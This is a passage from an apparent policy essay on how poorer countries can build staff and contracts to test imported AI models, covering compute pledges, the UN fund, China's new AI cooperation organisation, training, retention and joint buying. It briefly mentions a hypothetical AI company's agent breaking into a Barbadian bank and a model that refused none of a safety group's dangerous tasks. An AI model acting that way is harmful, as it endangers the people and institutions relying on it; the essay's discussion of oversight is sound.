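The only offer listed with both a funder and an amount is for the UK, one of the best-equipped countries in the world. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) reported in October that Nvidia would provide computing worth $50 million a year to leading British academic laboratories working on the safety of AI agents. A company gains more from specialists who can already use its chips, so such pledges are likely to go where capacity already exists.

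Guterres set the $3 billion target for his fund in February, at the AI summit in New Delhi. In July he was still promising to present recommendations for it soon, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). At the hypothetical $20 an hour used for the Swahili test, a five-person oversight team costs about $200,000 a year, so teams in 100 countries would cost $20 million a year, less than 1 per cent of the target. Governments negotiating the fund could ask for that share to be reserved for oversight, because projects that build or use AI will otherwise compete for all the money.

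Computing pools would help with oversight less than their prominence at the summit suggests. In the Swahili example, a private copy of the largest open-weight model needed 24 chips for ten hours, and staff time still made up three-quarters of the cost. Reserving 24 chips all year at the same price of $17 an hour each would cost a region about $3.6 million. A hundred tests would use the chips for only 1,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, and renting them for just those hours would cost about $408,000. The tests would also take some 60,000 hours of human work, or about 30 full-time people, so the region would run out of testers long before it ran out of chips.

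A permanent pool of computing power makes more sense if universities and companies also use it to adapt models to local languages, which takes far more computing than testing them does. Ministries could then book time on it for tests. But no pool would give a ministry access to the inside of a closed model.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The founders included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). *成立世界人工智能合作组织协定签署仪式在上海举行* (吴, 2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia among the founders. Eight more countries, including Viet Nam, Tanzania, Togo and Dominica, signed at the end of July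 (央视新闻, 2026, *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*).

The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) gives the organisation's aims as international cooperation, global governance, and the beneficial, safe and equitable development of AI. These aims are broad enough to include training evaluators, but they would also fit an organisation that only promoted the use of AI.

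China's legislature approved the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization on 6 November (北京日报, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Three days later the foreign ministry announced that China was the first country to ratify it. The ministry counted 38 founding members and promised a focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South (曹 and 孙, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026). It gave no budget and was still working to bring the organisation into operation, so it is too early to judge the organisation by how many people it has trained or what they learned.

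Membership could be valuable to an importing country that uses Chinese open-weight models. Chinese engineers know these models best, and an organisation based in Shanghai could arrange for foreign evaluators to work with those engineers. It could also share what Chinese regulators have learned from running a filing system for AI services, which few other countries have.

The host is also a major supplier, so the organisation may be reluctant to publish results that a small member would need to hear, such as the finding that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's dangerous tasks. Training from American or British bodies raises a similar problem, because those bodies depend on the goodwill of American developers. A government that learned from both sides could compare what each leaves out. This may become harder, since Brookings saw the US-China divide widen at that summer's meetings (*A summer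 of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026)).

### What happens after the course

Non-profit organisations such as AI Safety Asia and the Global Center on AI Governance, which produces the index by Adams and colleagues, also train officials. They can start without a treaty and can adapt a course to one region. But they rely on donors, and they can't create posts in which trained officials will use their skills.

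Older evidence on training suggests that this second limit matters a great deal. In 2008 the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group examined training that the bank had paid for. Most participants learned something, but only about half of the training clearly changed what they did at work or what their institutions could do. It worked better when organisers first identified what an organisation lacked and then helped participants apply the training at work. The training covered many fields but not AI. A course on evaluating models would probably have the same problem, especially since many ministries have no post for an evaluator.

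Course organisers tend to measure what is easy to measure. WHO, for example, tracks attendance and satisfaction at its medicines courses but has not yet systematically measured their effect. A training body for AI could measure effect at little cost by asking every participant, six months after each course, for one piece of work that used the training, such as a revised contract or a completed test. It could then publish the share who had one.

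Courses also fail when they teach everyone the same things. A general introduction to AI ethics won't help a procurement officer read a supplier's test report. The health ministry with the nurses' assistant would benefit more from a programme that differs by job and ends with a real task.

| Official | What to learn | First task after the course |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement officer | How to read test reports and write terms for ending a contract | Revise the next tender for an AI product |
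| Senior nurse | How to grade answers consistently | Grade 100 of the assistant's answers with a colleague and compare |
| Technician in the emergency team | How to decide which flaws to repair first | Make a list of overdue fixes in the ministry's systems |
| Engineer | How to run a test and check automatic grades | Repeat a published test in the local language |
| Head of department | How much a test result can support | Decide whether to renew one product, with reasons |

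All five tasks use the ministry's existing work, so nobody would have to invent an exercise. They also provide the engineer with colleagues who understand the results, which Cohen and Levinthal considered as important as the engineer's own knowledge.

The record in cybersecurity is similarly discouraging. Donors and assessors have worked on national cybersecurity for many years, partly through the maturity assessments that Albayaydh and Flechais studied, yet the poorest countries have six incident response teams between them. This suggests that assessments and advice rarely lead to permanent services without a budget for staff, though these countries might have had fewer teams without the help.

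### Keeping the people who were trained

An official who can test AI models has a skill that banks, telephone companies and foreign laboratories want. Britain's AI Security Institute makes up for lower pay with early access to models and plentiful computing power, but few importing countries can offer either.

Repeated small intakes cope with these losses better than one large course. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of trained staff leave each year and a donor can pay for 20 places.

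| Start of year | Staff left after training 20 at once | Staff left after training five a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 15 | 9 |
| 3 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 | 14 |

Both programmes have trained 20 people by the start of the fourth year, but the second leaves the government with more of them, and some have recent training. If the intake of five continues, the team levels off at 20 people, counted just after each course. If it stops, the team shrinks as the first one did. A programme that lasts three or four years can look successful at its final review and leave almost no trained staff in government a few years later. Donors could learn much more by counting the staff again three years after the last payment.

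A country can still benefit from trained staff who leave their jobs. An evaluator who moves from the health ministry to a local bank may make the bank's AI safer and may still answer former colleagues' questions. One who joins a laboratory in California is much harder to consult, though perhaps still a useful contact. Governments can require people to stay for a few years in return for training, but this works badly if the employer gives them no interesting work.

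Higher pay is the obvious way to keep trained staff, and donors often provide it through a separate unit. Pritchett and colleagues warned that such units depend on resources the rest of the government will never have. The units may also draw the best engineers from other ministries, so a new AI office could weaken the tax authority. A post shared with a university may last longer. The university could employ an evaluator who works two days a week for the ministry and spends the rest on research and teaching. If the evaluator left, one of the students might take the post.

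The most encouraging example is still ZaZiBoNa, the joint review of medicines in southern Africa, which has lasted more than a decade despite starting with agencies that kept losing staff. WHO's early support helped, but the program probably survived partly because the assessors were doing work their agencies had to do anyway, since every application they reviewed together needed a national decision.

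### Tools given once and ways of learning faster

The Nelson and Phelps model helps sort these differences. In it, the benefit of a gift of knowledge fades as the frontier advances, and a country stays closer to the frontier only if it learns faster.

Most of the offers are gifts in that sense, at least as their sponsors describe them. A pool of GPUs gives a region computing power it lacked, but the chips age and the models grow. A single course or a copied set of test questions also loses value over time. A written risk framework would last longer because it describes procedures, but it would not by itself teach anyone to carry them out.

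Paid posts, repeated joint tests and long placements with an experienced team can speed up learning. The UN-supported network of centres could do the same if the centres exchange staff for months at a time, but probably won't if they mostly exchange delegations. Greater transparency about serious incidents and near misses, which Guterres also requested, is one of the better offers because it would give officials new cases to study every month, as long as reading them is part of someone's job.

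The effect of a donor's money depends on how the donor spends it. With $200,000, a donor could hold a large regional workshop or employ a team of five for a year. The workshop would reach far more people and bring better publicity, but the team would learn more. A single year is hardly enough, though, and the donor should promise at least three. Sebastian Bastian, the Bahamian minister for innovation, warned in September that countries will gain little from new technology if they can't use it and keep it running themselves (The Tribune's *Bastian* (2026)).

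Gifts can still help. Evaluators without working computers can't learn by practising, however well their country pays them, and free software such as Inspect has saved experienced teams months of work. A donor should therefore ask what is stopping a particular team from running its next test. In many ministries it will be a lack of staff, though in some universities it may well be a lack of chips.

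### Buying together and borrowing with conditions

Training helps officials understand a problem, but they also need some power over the supplier. In Bridgetown, an interviewer asked Mottley about a case in which an AI company's agent breaks into a Barbadian bank. She agreed that the company should have to pay and that her government should have a "kill switch" to shut off the company's models in an emergency. That power, she said, "has to be a condition of the sale".

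Such a clause is worth having, but it covers only what the government buys, so it would not stop a criminal abroad from using the same model against the bank. For the clause to work, the government must also be able to manage without the product. If the nurses' assistant has replaced the printed guidelines, switching it off could endanger patients, and officials would hesitate to do it. The ministry could keep the old guidelines up to date and have clinics work without the assistant for one day a year. The contract should also specify who pays for the transition and whether the ministry keeps its records.

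Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a large developer could easily refuse its terms. Several countries buying together would be harder to refuse. The small states of the Eastern Caribbean have bought medicines jointly since the 1980s, and in July the Caribbean Telecommunications Union called for a structured regional framework for AI, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Caribbean charts united course for artificial intelligence* (2026).

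Seven health ministries could issue one tender for an AI assistant, with the same exit clause, the same secret test questions and the same duty to report incidents. They would need only one team to judge the bids. Joint buying is harder to coordinate because ministries have different budget years, laws and languages, and one that is in a hurry may break away and sign alone. It also works only if suppliers compete. If only one company offers a usable product, seven small customers may still have to accept its terms, unless a local firm can adapt an open-weight model instead.

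President Macron suggested a stronger version of the same idea in a video message to the summit. He argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, before they get access to markets. Europe can credibly threaten to deny access because it has hundreds of millions of customers, but a Caribbean country that made the same threat alone might lose the product.

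A development bank that pays for a digital system can also set terms before the ministry signs anything. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want lenders to require independent evaluation, because they think capacity develops when there is funded demand for it. Such a requirement could work quickly, but Mozambique's budget reforms are a warning against conditions that are easy to meet on paper, such as having an AI law or an evaluation office. The lender would learn more by holding back a final payment until the ministry's own staff had tested the system, found something wrong and shown what they changed. The loan would have to be large enough to pay those staff.

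Borrowers may reasonably distrust such terms when they come from the governments whose companies sell the AI. China's new organisation could offer them an alternative. Competition between sponsors might bring borrowers better offers of training, but it could also make it easier for them to avoid conditions on testing.

### Whether poor countries should spend on this at all

Guterres told the World AI Conference in July that a third of humanity is still offline. A finance minister in a country where clinics lack electricity could fairly ask why the country needs an AI evaluator. At the rate used earlier, two evaluators cost about $80,000 a year, which would pay for ten nurses if a nurse costs $8,000. Nobody could promise that the evaluators would do as much good.

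A government has much more reason to pay for testing once it has decided to buy AI. If the ministry signs a $2 million contract for the nurses' assistant, two evaluators add 4 per cent to the first year's cost. That is a modest price for finding out whether the assistant gives dangerous advice before thousands of patients receive it. A ministry that can't afford the 4 per cent should probably buy a smaller system.

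Supporters of the new funds can also reply that donors would never have spent their AI money on nurses. This is often true, but the programmes also take skilled people away from other work. An engineer who becomes an evaluator may leave behind a payment system that nobody else understands, and a senior official who attends every AI summit has less time for the budget. For the poorest countries, the main loss is skilled staff, even when a donor pays for everything.

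A low-income country without an incident response team should usually set one up first. The team would deal with ordinary fraud and hacking every day, and could also receive warnings about new models and press suppliers for repairs. Testing can begin as part of somebody's existing job, with help from a university, and grow when the government starts to depend on AI products. Until then, a ministry could ask for test results from a neighbouring country that uses the same assistant, if nurses in both countries work in the same language.
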